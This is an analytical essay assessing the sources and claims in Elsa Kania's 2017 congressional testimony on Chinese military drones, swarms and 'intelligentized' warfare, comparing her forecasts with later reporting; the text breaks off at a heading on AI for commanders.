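# Elsa Kania's 2017 testimony on Chinese unmanned systems and military AI

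## The 2017 hearing and the sources Kania used

On 23 February 2017 Elsa Kania, an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy, testified in Washington about the Chinese military's drones and its plans for artificial intelligence. In her written statement, *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kania, 2017), she argued that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) already had drones in all four of its services and expected AI to transform warfare. She thought China could keep pace with the United States in AI and might overtake it. In her spoken remarks she warned American planners that a military edge based on AI and unmanned systems would not last. She did not use classified intelligence, so the strength of her case depends on the quality of her public sources, most of them Chinese.

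### The Commission and what it wanted to know

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to monitor how economic relations with China affect American national security. Its twelve commissioners hold hearings and send Congress an annual report with non-binding recommendations. The second hearing of the 2017 cycle was on China's advanced weapons. The commission's *Hearing on China's Advanced Weapons* (2017) lists nine witnesses in three panels. One panel dealt with hypersonic and manoeuvrable re-entry vehicles and another with directed-energy and electromagnetic weapons. Kania sat on the last panel, which covered counterspace weapons (those that attack satellites), unmanned systems and AI.

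Kania testified alongside Todd Harrison, a defence budget and space analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and Kevin Pollpeter, a China researcher at the research organization CNA. Harrison began by saying that he was not a China expert, and both men spoke mainly about space. The commissioners therefore had no second specialist account of drones and AI to compare with Kania's.

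James Talent, a former senator, co-chaired the hearing. According to the transcript in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Advanced Weapons* (2017), he told the witnesses that the Commission hoped to learn how far along each weapon was in research and development, what purposes Chinese military, industrial and academic writers discussed for it, what constraints China might face, and how the United States should respond. Kania's sources suit the question about purposes very well because it concerns what Chinese writers discussed. They are much less suited to establishing a weapon's stage of development, and this causes most of the problems with her evidence.

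### Terms a reader needs

The PLA is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party, and its top command body is the Central Military Commission (CMC), chaired by Xi Jinping. Informatized warfare (信息化) is the PLA's term for war decided by networks, sensors and the control of information. Intelligentized warfare (智能化) is its term for a later form of war in which AI matters as much as information technology does now. Kania conceded in a note that "smart" was a possible translation, but she preferred "intelligentization" because the journal *China Military Science* had used it and because it kept the parallel with "informatization". In February 2017, PLA writers were still arguing that intelligentization should be the next official stage after informatization, though the parallel wording makes it sound as if it already was.

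The Third Offset was the Pentagon's programme, announced in 2014, to regain a military lead through technologies such as AI and autonomy. The name refers to two earlier efforts, the second of which gave American forces precision weapons and stealth. Harrison told the commissioners that an offset should exploit a country's enduring strengths, and that "Technology is a fleeting advantage." He reached the same conclusion about the Third Offset as Kania did, but without using her Chinese evidence.

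Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's national policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies. It affects both what Kania's sources describe and how to read them. A university robotics laboratory may be working for the PLA, so its publications may be evidence about the PLA. But the policy alone doesn't show that a given laboratory has such a link, and Kania said only that it was "not unlikely" that civilian advances would reach military use.

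In the PLA reorganization of 2015–16, Xi broke up the old general departments, replaced the regional commands with five theatre commands, renamed the missile force the Rocket Force, and set up a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare. Many of Kania's sources predate these changes and describe offices that no longer existed when she testified. She had to infer which successor had inherited which drones and which powers over procurement, so she often writes "likely" and "may have" in her pages on organization.

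### What each kind of source can prove

The statement is 27 pages long and has 170 notes. The sources cited range from PLA textbooks to internet rumour, and a reader who gives them equal weight will misjudge the evidence.

PLA textbooks are Kania's most reliable sources on how the PLA thinks about war. She took the phrase "unmanned, intangible, silent warfare" from the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, by the strategy department of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main centre for research on doctrine. For drones that strike an enemy carrier or help to assault a reef, she cited the National Defense University's 2015 book of the same name. These institutional works are good evidence of what the PLA as a body takes seriously, but they don't show that any unit can carry out such operations. The PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms has an entry for "intelligent weapon", meaning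 one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, so the category was official well before the Pentagon announced the Third Offset. However, the entry only defines a type of weapon and doesn't set out a theory of a new kind of war.

The best source in the notes on what the PLA's leaders wanted is an August 2016 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal. The CMC's Joint Staff Department published it under its own name and called for a joint command system that would use AI, big data and cloud computing. Because the department was writing about its own job, one can fairly read the article as institutional policy, or at least ambition. Kania reported no budget or deadline from it.

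Signed commentaries in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, and on its associated websites are less authoritative. Each shows that an officer or academic holds a view and that the editors were willing to print it. The written statement cites only one signed article for the testimony's best-known idea, the "battlefield singularity" at which combat becomes too fast for human commanders to keep up.

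Kania also used technical journal articles and procurement notices, which give evidence of research and spending. The articles show which people and institutes were working on a problem. One from 2013, on commanding mixed formations of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, came from researchers affiliated with the Navy Equipment Department. Procurement notices are stronger evidence because they show that someone in the PLA wanted something enough to request it. Kania found one from August 2016 on data links for "bee swarm" drones, including network architecture, navigation and resistance to jamming. Such a notice shows demand, but not that anyone delivered. A request for research on jamming also suggests that jamming was a problem.

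Kania searched Google's patent database for Chinese terms for drone swarms and listed six institutions that seemed to be working on them, including Tsinghua University and a research institute of the state-owned electronics group CETC. Such a search can show who filed and on what subject, but it can't distinguish military projects from civilian ones, and it misses whatever China patents in secret.

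Claims about hardware have the weakest support. CETC advertised a drone data link as hard to jam and able to carry 300 megabits per second, but it was also selling the link. An air show exhibit may be a flying aircraft or only a model. Kania noted that one supersonic stealth drone had appeared as a model in 2007 and that she could find no credible information on its current status. Western press reports sometimes add independent reporting and sometimes only repeat a claim. The headline of one *Jane's* article in her notes, on a large reconnaissance drone about to enter service, ends with the words "says report". The weakest claim is that the same drone might guide the DF-21D, an anti-ship ballistic missile. Kania openly labelled this as online rumour and Russian media reports that Chinese media had repeated, so the claim may have only one source, or none, despite appearing in two languages.

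Kania's wording showed how well supported much of this material was, with "reportedly" for thinly supported claims and "appears to" for inferences. Her mistakes were usually about whom she said held a view. She wrote, "The PLA expects that advances in artificial intelligence will revolutionize warfare," but her note cites only one article from Xinhua, the state news agency. She also attributed the "unmanned, intangible, and silent" forecast to the PLA, and that attribution is sound because the source is the Academy's textbook.

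### One web page behind four notes

Kania wrote that the CMC reportedly had an expert group on intelligent unmanned systems, which "may reflect a redoubled focus" on such systems. She later wrote that the group might set objectives and requirements and perhaps liaise with universities and industry. Her source for the group was a web page dated 10 October 2016, on a site with a commercial address rather than a military or government one. Four of her notes cite this page, two of them for a separate point about a test zone for driverless vehicles.

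A group like the one Kania described probably existed. The Beijing Institute of Technology describes one of its robotics researchers, Xiao Xiangjiang, as an expert in a professional group under the CMC's Science and Technology Commission and in another, on applications of AI, under the CMC's Equipment Development Department. Both have different names from the group Kania described, so they show that groups of this kind existed but don't confirm hers. The lack of a second source is only weak evidence against her account, because Chinese institutions often hide the names of such groups. For example, Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the six institutions on Kania's swarm list, introduces a professor as office director of "a certain" national-level expert group on the military side, and as head of another group whose title it partly replaces with the letters XX.

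The inference from the group's existence to a "redoubled focus" is weaker. Kania reported that an older expert group on drones, under the former General Armaments Department, may have reappeared under that department's successor after the reorganization. The group on intelligent systems could have a similar history, in which case its new name would reflect the reorganization as much as a new priority. A founding date, a list of members or a record of projects would help distinguish these possibilities, but she cited none.

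### When a literature goes quiet

Kania made a bolder inference in note 87. She had suggested that drones could guide long-range missiles to ships beyond the horizon, and cited two Chinese technical articles from 2010, one of them on using drones to help ballistic missiles hit aircraft carriers. She noted that fewer publications had addressed the topic in the several years before her testimony, and wrote that this "could be an indication of a transition from conceptualization to actualization", meaning that engineers might have moved from studying the idea to building it.

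David Chen, an independent analyst on the morning panel, also read silence this way. He told the commissioners that open literature is a good leading indicator of what Chinese industry is working on, but that past a certain point "it's going to go dark." He drew a more cautious conclusion than Kania did, that someone in his position would find the details of a programme hard to evaluate.

Publication could have fallen for many other reasons. The PLA may have classified the subject while it was still only a study. It may have dropped the idea, perhaps because satellites or over-the-horizon radar promised to do the job better. The authors may have had nothing more to say about a simple concept, or moved on to topics that were easier to publish. The search may also have missed later papers that used different keywords. Kania gave no count of articles by year, so it is hard to know how large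 the fall was.

A little probability shows how much this matters. Let *F* be the hypothesis that the PLA was moving the system into service, and *D* that it had dropped the idea. On seeing the literature go quiet, one should update like this:

$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{quiet})}{P(D \mid \text{quiet})} = \frac{P(F)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(\text{quiet} \mid F)}{P(\text{quiet} \mid D)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that papers on a system have a 90% chance of stopping if it enters service and an 80% chance if it is abandoned. The last fraction is then 1.125, so the odds barely change. The absence of papers would be strong evidence for *F* only if researchers usually kept publishing on abandoned ideas.

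When Kania discussed AI in cruise missiles, however, she treated research that had "continued consistently" since the early 2000s as support for the view that China had made at least initial progress. If both steady and falling publication count as signs of progress, publication rates can't be used to test whether China made any. Her claim in note 87 is appropriately hedged with "could be," and it gives researchers a good reason to look for further evidence, such as purchases of the relevant data links or drones exercising with missile brigades. But it is very weak evidence that the PLA had the capability.

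### The limits she stated

Kania was open about how uncertain her material was. In her first note she warned of the "unknown veracity" of open sources, and she described the information on drones in development as limited and often dubious. Under questioning she said that most of her research relied on Chinese media and academics, and that she could not say how stealthy China's supposedly stealthy drone was. She also told the commissioners that she lacked a technical background. When a Chinese engineer promised a cruise missile with intelligent sensing and navigation, she found it hard to know what he meant or how close such a missile was. She asked for more open-source and classified research, and for more people with technical training to work on both.

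Kania's lack of engineering training is a more serious gap than her lack of classified access. An outsider with that training can at least ask whether a claimed data rate or a swarm demonstration is impressive. Kania trained in the PLA's strategic writing, the subject of her undergraduate thesis at Harvard, and she is most reliable when she reports what Chinese strategists were telling one another.

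### Is commentary doctrine?

A sceptic can object that officers who publish articles about future war are not setting policy, and that an article in *PLA Daily* does not commit the PLA to buy or train for anything. Later research partly supports this objection. More than four years after the hearing, Bassler and Noon (2021) reported in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization, "let alone a formal plan", and they called the theorists' writings "not authoritative". Pollpeter, Kania's fellow witness, and Kerrigan (2021) similarly found in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* that Chinese articles on the subject reflected a continuing debate. If the question was still open in 2021, the 2016 commentaries could not have expressed a settled doctrine.

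One reason analysts use commentary is that they have little else to read. In *China's Military Is Becoming More Powerful by the Day*, Kania acknowledged that the PLA's operational regulations, where analysts would look for actual doctrine, may remain opaque. This lack of alternatives doesn't show that analysts are right to trust the commentary.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, recalls that China's 2002 defence white paper declared that war was moving towards "informationization". Chinese military writers then argued for years about what that meant, and their arguments became the foundation of the PLA's theory and doctrine. On this view, the PLA makes doctrine through debate, so an outsider who waits for the finished text will be years late. Intelligentization seems to have partly followed the same course. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) argues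 that the National Defense University's 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* made intelligentization the dominant paradigm of future conflict. Kania had cited the 2015 version of that textbook.

Any reader of the record should still want to know how often PLA debates produce no results, because informatization is a single precedent and a famous success.

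## Drones and other unmanned vehicles in the testimony

It is easier to establish whether the PLA flies a particular drone than whether it has a doctrine, because aircraft in service eventually appear at airfields, in exercises or on radar. The BZK-005, a reconnaissance drone that can reportedly stay in the air for 40 hours, had already been seen when Kania testified. Japanese media reported that fighters had intercepted one over the East China Sea in 2013. In May 2016, Fox News cited satellite images in reporting another on Woody Island in the South China Sea.

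### What each service had in 2017

Kania wrote without qualification that the navy had a limited number of BZK-005s and that the air force had more recently begun to fly them. She also wrote without qualification about the GJ-1, the air force's armed drone, which she compared to the American Predator. It can find a target and attack it with precision weapons, and the air force used it this way in Peace Mission 2014, a counterterrorism exercise with other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. The navy also had the smaller Silver Eagle for electronic warfare and relaying communications.

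The army had drone battalions or smaller drone units in all five theatre commands. Kania wrote that most of their aircraft "appear to be" small models, such as the ASN-207, which scouts the battlefield, relays radio traffic and jams signals. Some soldiers had hand-launched drones.

Kania said that all four services flew drones, but her claim is firm for only three of them. She inferred it for the Rocket Force, which "appears to have fielded" drones. Citing a 2013 think-tank report, she named two missile bases whose brigades "may have" them. One of the bases was in Anhui province, within reach of Taiwan. She said the new Strategic Support Force "will probably" use drones for electronic warfare, but she didn't know whether one group of reconnaissance drones had moved to that force or stayed with the Joint Staff Department.

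Kania had much less to report on unmanned ground and underwater vehicles than on aircraft. The army had tested a small ground vehicle in 2015 and held a competition for such vehicles in 2016. The navy "likely" had several versions of the Zhishui, an underwater vehicle from Harbin Engineering University, but Kania saw no sign that it had bought any other underwater vehicle.

Byron Dorgan, a commissioner and former senator, noticed that Kania's paragraph on underwater vehicles was short and asked about their future as weapons, according to the transcript from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. She called the Zhishui "relatively unsophisticated" and said that well over a dozen institutes were working on other designs, from a robotic fish to a vehicle that could carry a torpedo. She said China's navy was weak at hunting submarines and mentioned talk of an "underwater great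 wall", a network of sensors that might include such vehicles. She added that she had not yet studied the area deeply.

### What was on the way, and what arrived

Kania described six aircraft that the PLA might acquire. She warned that the PLA often chooses among competing designs, so it may not buy a drone even if the drone flies well. Foreign armed forces had bought the Caihong series, for example, but she had no evidence that the PLA had.

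The Yilong-2, a larger and faster relative of the GJ-1, appeared at the Zhuhai Airshow in 2016, and Kania thought the air force might adopt it. The Soar Dragon, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone, was closest to service. Its makers first showed it in 2006, a prototype appeared in photographs in 2011, and it reportedly first flew in 2013. State media reported in late 2016 that it was in final testing, ten years after it was first shown, so a new model at an air show may still be years from service.

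Kania had less information on the other four. The partly stealthy Sky Wing had reportedly begun tests around 2008, and an export version was exhibited in 2016. The Sharp Sword, a stealth drone able to carry precision weapons, first flew in 2013, and little had been reported about it since. For the Divine Eagle, which has two fuselages and radars meant to detect stealth aircraft, she relied on online sources. She dated its first flight to early 2015 in her written testimony and late 2015 in her spoken testimony. She knew the Dark Sword, a supersonic design, only from a model.

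She correctly judged that "certain of these" aircraft were on track to enter service within several years. Kania (2020) reported in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that the air force was using the GJ-2, its version of the Yilong-2. The Soar Dragon entered service as the WZ-7, and in October 2019 the PLA paraded the GJ-11, a stealth drone developed from the Sharp Sword, through Beijing. The Divine Eagle took longer. According to FlightGlobal, the Pentagon's 2025 report on the PLA described it as only "semi-operational", and Air Data News linked that status to a deployment in the South China Sea.

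The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that a Rocket Force drone unit provided reconnaissance during Joint Sword-2024B in October 2024, the first time one had done so in an exercise aimed at Taiwan. This supports Kania's inference about the Rocket Force, one of her less certain entries, but it can't show what the missile brigades had in 2017.

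| System | Kania in 2017 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| BZK-005 | In service with navy and air force | May have flown around Taiwan during patrols in 2024 (Department of War) |
| GJ-1 | In service with air force | Still in use in 2020 (Kania) |
| Yilong-2 | On show; might enter service | In air force use by 2020 as the GJ-2 (Kania) |
| Divine Eagle | First flight apparently in 2015 | "Semi-operational" in the 2025 Pentagon report (FlightGlobal) |
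| Rocket Force drones | Apparently with missile brigades | Took part in a Taiwan exercise in October 2024 (Department of War) |
| Strategic Support Force drones | Probable | The PLA dissolved the force in April 2024 (Department of War) |
| Navy underwater vehicles | Zhishui likely in service | A different craft, the HN-1 glider, joined exercises in 2018 (Kania) |

Kania's main example at sea was the Jinghai, an uncrewed boat from Shanghai University that could reportedly navigate and avoid obstacles by itself. It sailed around the Paracel and Spratly islands in 2013. Two PLA equipment departments had evaluated it, which she took as "perhaps an indication" that the navy meant to acquire such a boat, but the customers she named were civilian maritime agencies. In September 2018 a state shipbuilder showed a different vessel, the JARI, which Kania later described as reportedly designed for the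 navy and for export.

In 2017 Kania told the commissioners that Chinese drones seemed not yet equal to American ones. In December 2024 the Pentagon found that the Chinese air force was rapidly closing the gap in producing and fielding drones, according to FlightGlobal and DefenseScoop. This matches the direction of her forecast, although the gap had not yet closed.

### How a drone could guide a missile to a ship

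Most of the missions Kania listed were familiar: scouting, directing artillery, striking targets, jamming radars and patrolling disputed waters. Guiding missiles to ships beyond the horizon was more ambitious and would matter a great deal to an American carrier group.

The difficulty is the curve of the earth. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a radar *h*₁ metres up can see an object *h*₂ metres up only to a distance, in kilometres, of about

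$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

A coastal radar on a 100-metre hill loses sight of a 30-metre mast at about 64 kilometres. A drone at 15,000 metres could in principle see the same mast from about 530 kilometres. Kania did not spell out how the PLA would use this advantage, but the sequence would be roughly as follows:

1. A satellite or long-range radar gives the drone an area to search.
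2. The drone finds and identifies the ship, then works out the ship's position from its own position and the range and bearing to the target.
3. It sends the position to a command post, directly if a ground station is in view and otherwise through a satellite or another drone.
4. The missile unit estimates where the ship will be when the missile arrives, and fires.
5. The drone keeps watching and sends corrections, which the missile can use if it carries a suitable receiver.
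6. Near the target, the missile's own seeker takes over. The drone, if it is still flying, reports the damage.

The corrections matter because a carrier at 30 knots covers 11 kilometres in 12 minutes, so a missile aimed at its old position might arrive with the ship outside its seeker's view.

A drone that can see a carrier is also in the carrier's line of sight and within reach of its fighters. When Carolyn Bartholomew, who chaired the Commission, asked what could hold China back, Kania said a major open question was whether drones could survive against an equal opponent. Stealth would help, but she said some assessments of the stealth drone's design suggested it might be less stealthy than its makers hoped.

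The missile mission was a sound idea, even though Kania had little direct evidence that the PLA could carry it out. But drones may now matter less to it. A Department of War report describes them as one part of a targeting network that also includes over-the-horizon radars, ships and hundreds of satellites. Drones would be most valuable if the satellites failed, a use Kania foresaw, at least for communications. The report also suggests that the PLA's harder problem is organizational. The PLA would probably struggle to assess the damage from a strike on Taiwan fast enough to recommend another, because of the coordination involved.

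### Engines, sensors and data links

Kania listed engines, sensors and data links as the weak points of Chinese drones. Her sources were a little old for such a fast-moving industry. She cited a Chinese science newspaper that had called engines a bottleneck in September 2015, and a June 2013 *China Daily* article that compared Chinese data links and onboard electronics unfavourably with American ones. She gave no details about the sensors. Engines have remained a problem for Chinese military aviation generally. The Department of War reports that China has sought more Russian aircraft engines and that Russia has been reluctant to supply them, but those engines are for combat aircraft, so this is only indirect evidence about drones.

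Kania also discussed data links, which carry commands to a drone and bring its pictures back. The CH-4, one of the Caihong drones, had needed a direct line of sight to its controllers, which limited it to 250 kilometres. In the summer of 2016, its makers demonstrated control by satellite at up to 1,000 kilometres. Kania saw that China might eventually operate drones overseas from a distance, as the United States did. But by her own account the PLA had not bought the CH-4, so the figures only show what Chinese industry could do.

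The other number was the 300 megabits per second that CETC advertised for its new link. If one compressed video stream takes 10 megabits per second, the link could carry thirty of them. But such speed tends to conflict with the resistance to jamming that CETC also advertised. A common defence against jamming is to spread a signal over a much wider band than it needs. The protection this gives is roughly

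$$G = \frac{W}{R}$$

where *W* is the width of the band and *R* is the data rate. With 100 megahertz to use, simple flight commands at 10 kilobits per second get a gain of 10,000, and a 10-megabit video stream gets a gain of 10. To give the full 300 megabits even that gain of 10 would take 3 gigahertz, half of the entire Ku band in which CETC's link operates. Engineers have other defences, such as narrow beams, and CETC may well have improved on its older links. Harrison made a related point about satellites: protecting them against jamming is harder at very high data rates, though possible (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission).

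### Does jamming push the PLA toward autonomy?

Kania said "it is possible" that the weakness of data links would lead the PLA to rely less on satellite control than the United States does and to move faster toward drones that can operate without instructions. The PLA expects to fight amid heavy jamming and trains for it, and drones under satellite control are especially exposed to jamming and hacking. The PLA understands this risk well, because Chinese engineers had studied how to jam American Global Hawk drones and, according to media reports, the PLA had jammed them over the South China Sea.

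Her premises are reasonable, but they don't fully support her conclusion. A military that fears jamming can also make its links more resistant or add more satellites, and Kania's own evidence shows that the PLA was exploring more resistant links. In a March 2016 research notice, the navy sought ways to protect drones from interference and decoy signals. The arithmetic above suggests that a link carrying only short commands is much easier to protect than one carrying video, so a drone can still receive orders after losing its video feed.

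The argument also fits some missions better than others. An attack drone with a fixed target could stop transmitting after launch. Autonomy can help a drone that relays a ship's position to fly and search, but the drone still needs a working link to send that position to the missile unit. The argument is much stronger for underwater vehicles, since radio waves fade quickly in seawater and a submerged vehicle often has to operate alone whether or not anyone is jamming it.

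Commissioner Larry Wortzel asked about using directed energy against autonomous weapons. Kania answered that even an intelligent drone depends on sensors that an opponent could disrupt.

Later evidence suggests that the PLA has pursued both autonomy and communications that are harder to disrupt. The Department of War reports that the PLA drew lessons from the war in Ukraine about autonomous platforms and distributed satellite communications, and has sought to build both into its forces and training. China is launching large constellations of communications satellites into low orbit, which should make its links harder to cut. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, noted the Pentagon's finding that China was putting more AI into its unmanned systems. None of this shows that China is moving toward autonomy faster than the United States, which has the same reasons to fear jamming.

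Kania pointed out in 2020 that nobody can judge how autonomous a drone is by looking at it. The GJ-1's designer called it "highly intelligent" because it could land by itself when something unexpected happened. That ability is useful when the control link breaks, but it involves far less autonomy than choosing targets alone.

### Did the PLA take to drones more readily?

Harrison told the commissioners that American forces were still catching up culturally in areas where crewed systems had come first, and that China might not have the same habits to overcome. Kania agreed, saying that the PLA "seems to embrace unmanned systems rather more than the U.S ...". She pointed to its forecasts of unmanned warfare, its investment in training and the fame of one early drone operator, whom the PLA had hailed as a "gold medal" operator.

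Ten months later, Kania wrote about the PLA's drone personnel in an article for The Strategy Bridge, *The Human Factor in the “Unmanned” Systems of the People's Liberation Army*. Much of it supports what she had told the Commission. The PLA started its first course for drone operators and technicians in 1994 and drafted a training outline in 2001. Nearly a dozen military academies had taught the subject. Xi Jinping had met Ju Xiaocheng, a sergeant known as the "golden launcher" for his perfect record, and told him to "cultivate good personnel". Kania found no obvious resistance to drones inside the PLA, though she acknowledged that there could be some.

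Other details are less flattering to the PLA. Ju had taught an estimated 80% of its drone specialists, a remarkable achievement that also suggests a narrow training system. In the mid-2000s, instruction often depended on one person's experience. Li Changyong, who took over an army drone battalion in 2012, had to compile lengthy operating rules for his unit's aircraft himself, and Kania found similar stories from other army units. Some units could not train as often as they wanted because airspace was limited, perhaps by competition with crewed aircraft. Li Hao, the air force's best-known drone pilot, took up drones in 2010 after he could no longer continue as a conventional pilot, which may suggest that the air force did not prefer drones.

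Most of these stories come from Chinese military media, which often celebrate model soldiers who overcome shortages. They are better evidence of what the leadership wanted to encourage than of how pilots felt. Official enthusiasm has lasted. The Washington Times (2026) described a September 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper that heavily emphasized stealth and drones in future air war. But enthusiasm is easy to print, and a pilot who resents no longer flying crewed aircraft is unlikely to say so in that newspaper.

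The comparison with the United States is weaker still, because American trouble in recruiting and keeping drone crews came to light during continuous combat operations, which the PLA's drone units had yet to face. Kania's article suggests that the PLA may have avoided some of the same difficulties because it was building its force in peacetime.

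## The PLA's move toward intelligentized warfare

Kania saw drones as the early part of a larger shift. Her central claim was that PLA strategists expected AI to change warfare as deeply as computers and networks had. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul note in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) that Chinese leaders place mechanization, the PLA's adoption of modern machinery, before informatization and intelligentization. In an informatized fleet, every ship can see on its screens what any other ship's radar detects. In an intelligentized fleet, software would also identify the contacts, suggest which ship should fire at which target and perhaps give the order.

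### The Third Offset and AlphaGo

Kania thought two events had sharpened the PLA's interest. PLA writers followed the Third Offset closely, and in January 2016 Pang Hongliang used it to predict where military technology was heading, in a *PLA Daily* article under a headline announcing the dawn of a revolution of intelligentization. Kania cited him and Major General Hu Xiaofeng on the fear of an American "technological surprise attack", a sudden lead that China could not counter.

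Google's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go, in a match that ended on 15 March 2016. Chen Hanghui's article on how AI would change the rules of war appeared on a PLA website on 18 March, and Hu's article on the match followed in *PLA Daily* on 24 March. By early April, *China Military Science* had published a summary of a workshop on the match and the "intelligentization" of command. Kania adopted this article's wording. In August, the CMC's Joint Staff Department cited the match as proof of what AI could do for command, testing plans and decision support.

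The AlphaGo match showed that a machine could out-search people in a closed game, which is only weak evidence that it could help run a war. Staff officers were understandably impressed, because AlphaGo's method resembles military planning. It used one neural network to propose promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it searched ahead through the likely replies, much as a staff drafts several plans and plays each one out. But AlphaGo had practised on millions of games against itself, which was possible because Go has fixed rules, a board that both players can see and a definite result, none of which a commander has.

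Hu was well placed to know the difference. He was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, and Xi personally signed the order for one of his awards, according to the translator's notes to *Reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, an article Hu later wrote with Rong Ming for *PLA Daily*. His views therefore deserve more weight than those in most signed commentaries.

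The idea predates both events. In her notes, Kania cites a 2004 article on the "intelligentization" of missiles, a 2010 article on intelligentized command systems and a 2012 Academy of Military Science book that forecast "informationized intelligent warfare". In 2016, the CMC department responsible for joint operations took up a subject that engineers and academics had been discussing for years.

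### From PLA journals to Party policy

In October 2017, eight months after the hearing, Xi told the Party's 19th Congress to speed up the development of military intelligentization. This is the best support for Kania's reading of the 2016 commentaries, because Xi, as chairman of the CMC, had turned a term from military journals into an instruction. The instruction was vague, however, and four years later analysts could still find no agreed definition of the term.

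The Chinese text of the government's 2019 defence white paper is more cautious than the English version. Dahm (2020) compared the two in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*. The English version reads "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", whereas the Chinese describes informatized warfare as itself evolving, with signs of intelligentized warfare emerging. Dahm concluded that PLA writers mostly saw intelligentized warfare as a highly developed form of informatized warfare. The aim was still to paralyse an enemy by attacking the networks that hold its forces together, and AI would help find the weak points faster.

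This qualifies Kania's claim that the PLA expected AI to "fundamentally alter the character of warfare". She was right about how much importance the PLA would attach to AI, but she made the break with earlier doctrine sound sharper than it later proved. Dahm also found that the Chinese military scholars he read all believed China was well behind the United States in military AI, while Kania had written that China might overtake the United States in AI as a whole. Both could be true, since a country can have excellent AI companies and a military that is slow to use their work.

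In July 2026, Xi again called for more military use of AI and autonomous technology at a Politburo study session, according to the Ukrainian news report *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026).

### How civilian AI was meant to reach the PLA

Kania expected the PLA to draw on civilian AI work that the state was already funding. The Five-Year Plan for 2016–20 called for breakthroughs in AI, and a separate three-year plan covered its use in unmanned systems and cyber security. The science ministry had asked experts to draft an AI plan through 2030, which the government published in July 2017. In January 2017, the Party had also set up a commission on military-civil fusion, headed by Xi.

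Kania's best example of military-civil fusion was Li Deyi, who directed the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, had posts at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and worked on self-driving cars. He was also a major general, president of the China Command and Control Society, and deputy director of the CMC's 61st Research Institute, which had led the development of the PLA's integrated command platform. Through him, ideas from civilian research could easily reach the people who built command systems. But Kania named no technology that had moved from civilian to military use in this way, and the fact that one man held so many posts may also mean that the PLA had few people like him.

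She also made the transfer of civilian technology to military use sound too simple. She told the commissioners that a self-driving system "can just as easily be applied to an autonomously-operating tank". But a tank may have to cross open country under jamming and fire, without the lanes, maps and satellite navigation available to a car.

Later procurement data give a fairer measure of military-civil fusion. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers 2,857 AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They went to 1,560 organizations, so the PLA was reaching beyond its usual suppliers. But only 338 of these organizations won more than one contract, and state-owned firms and research institutions with long-standing PLA ties were still the leading suppliers.

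### Swarms

Kania wrote that swarms of cheap drones might overwhelm the defences of an aircraft carrier. The attraction is easy to show. Suppose *N* drones attack a ship that can fire at no more than *M* of them before they arrive, and each shot succeeds with probability *p*. The expected number that get through is

$$L = N - p\,\min(N, M)$$

If *M* is 30 and *p* is 0.8, then 4 of 20 drones get through, compared with 43 of 67. Sending a little over three times as many drones gets more than ten times as many past the guns. These figures are only illustrative. They leave out the hardest part for the attacker, which is getting the drones close to the carrier and hitting something important, since small drones have short ranges and light warheads. Kania did not explain how the PLA would do this.

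Kania's main evidence was a flight of nearly seventy drones that CETC and Tsinghua University revealed in November 2016. In *Swarms at War*, an article she wrote for the Jamestown Foundation later in 2017, she gave the exact number as 67 and described small fixed-wing aircraft that communicated with one another without a central controller. This was real swarming, but it took place on a friendly range. Chinese media also showed an attack on a missile launcher alongside the flight, but the attack was computer-generated. In June 2017, CETC flew 119 drones.

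The display of 1,000 drones at Guangzhou in February 2017 is much weaker evidence. A thousand drones can fly preprogrammed paths without communicating with each other, so their number does not show that they can coordinate. In her written statement, Kania presented the display as a record-breaking demonstration of swarming techniques, without mentioning who had staged it. In the later article she gave a description that would have served the Commission better, attributing the display to a private company and calling its sophistication and any military connection unclear.

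The PLA has since moved well beyond air shows. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA is developing swarms that can identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on their own. In March 2026, state television showed the whole operation of Atlas, a swarm system with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle.

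CETC itself has warned against judging swarms by their size. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarized an article from a CETC institute, which argued that a swarm can look impressive without being effective in combat. CETC considered swarms of identical drones mature and said they could regroup after losses or jamming. It said work was unfinished on mixing different types of vehicle, adapting tactics against an opponent, and operating across air, land and sea. It also complained of duplicated projects and hype. Because CETC sells swarms, its admissions are more convincing than its claims of success. The unfinished capabilities are also much of what an attack on a carrier group would need.

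### Missiles

Kania relied mainly on Wang Changqing, a designer at the state missile maker CASIC, for her discussion of AI in missiles. He promised cruise missiles with "a very high level of artificial intelligence and automation" that commanders could steer in real time, reassign in flight, or fire and forget. In a fuller presentation, he described missiles with a degree of "cognition" and the ability to learn.

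Kania wrote that it was "infeasible to verify these claims", but thought it plausible that China had made at least initial progress. That conclusion depends on what counts as AI. Fire-and-forget missiles are decades old, and the US Navy has been able to redirect some Tomahawks in flight since 2004. Wang described something new only in his remarks about learning and cognition, and he gave no test results for them.

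The PLA's requests since then have been narrower and more believable. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter and to help torpedoes home in on their targets. A missile that recognizes a ship more reliably would matter a great deal in a war, and it would not need to learn anything in flight.

### AI for commanders
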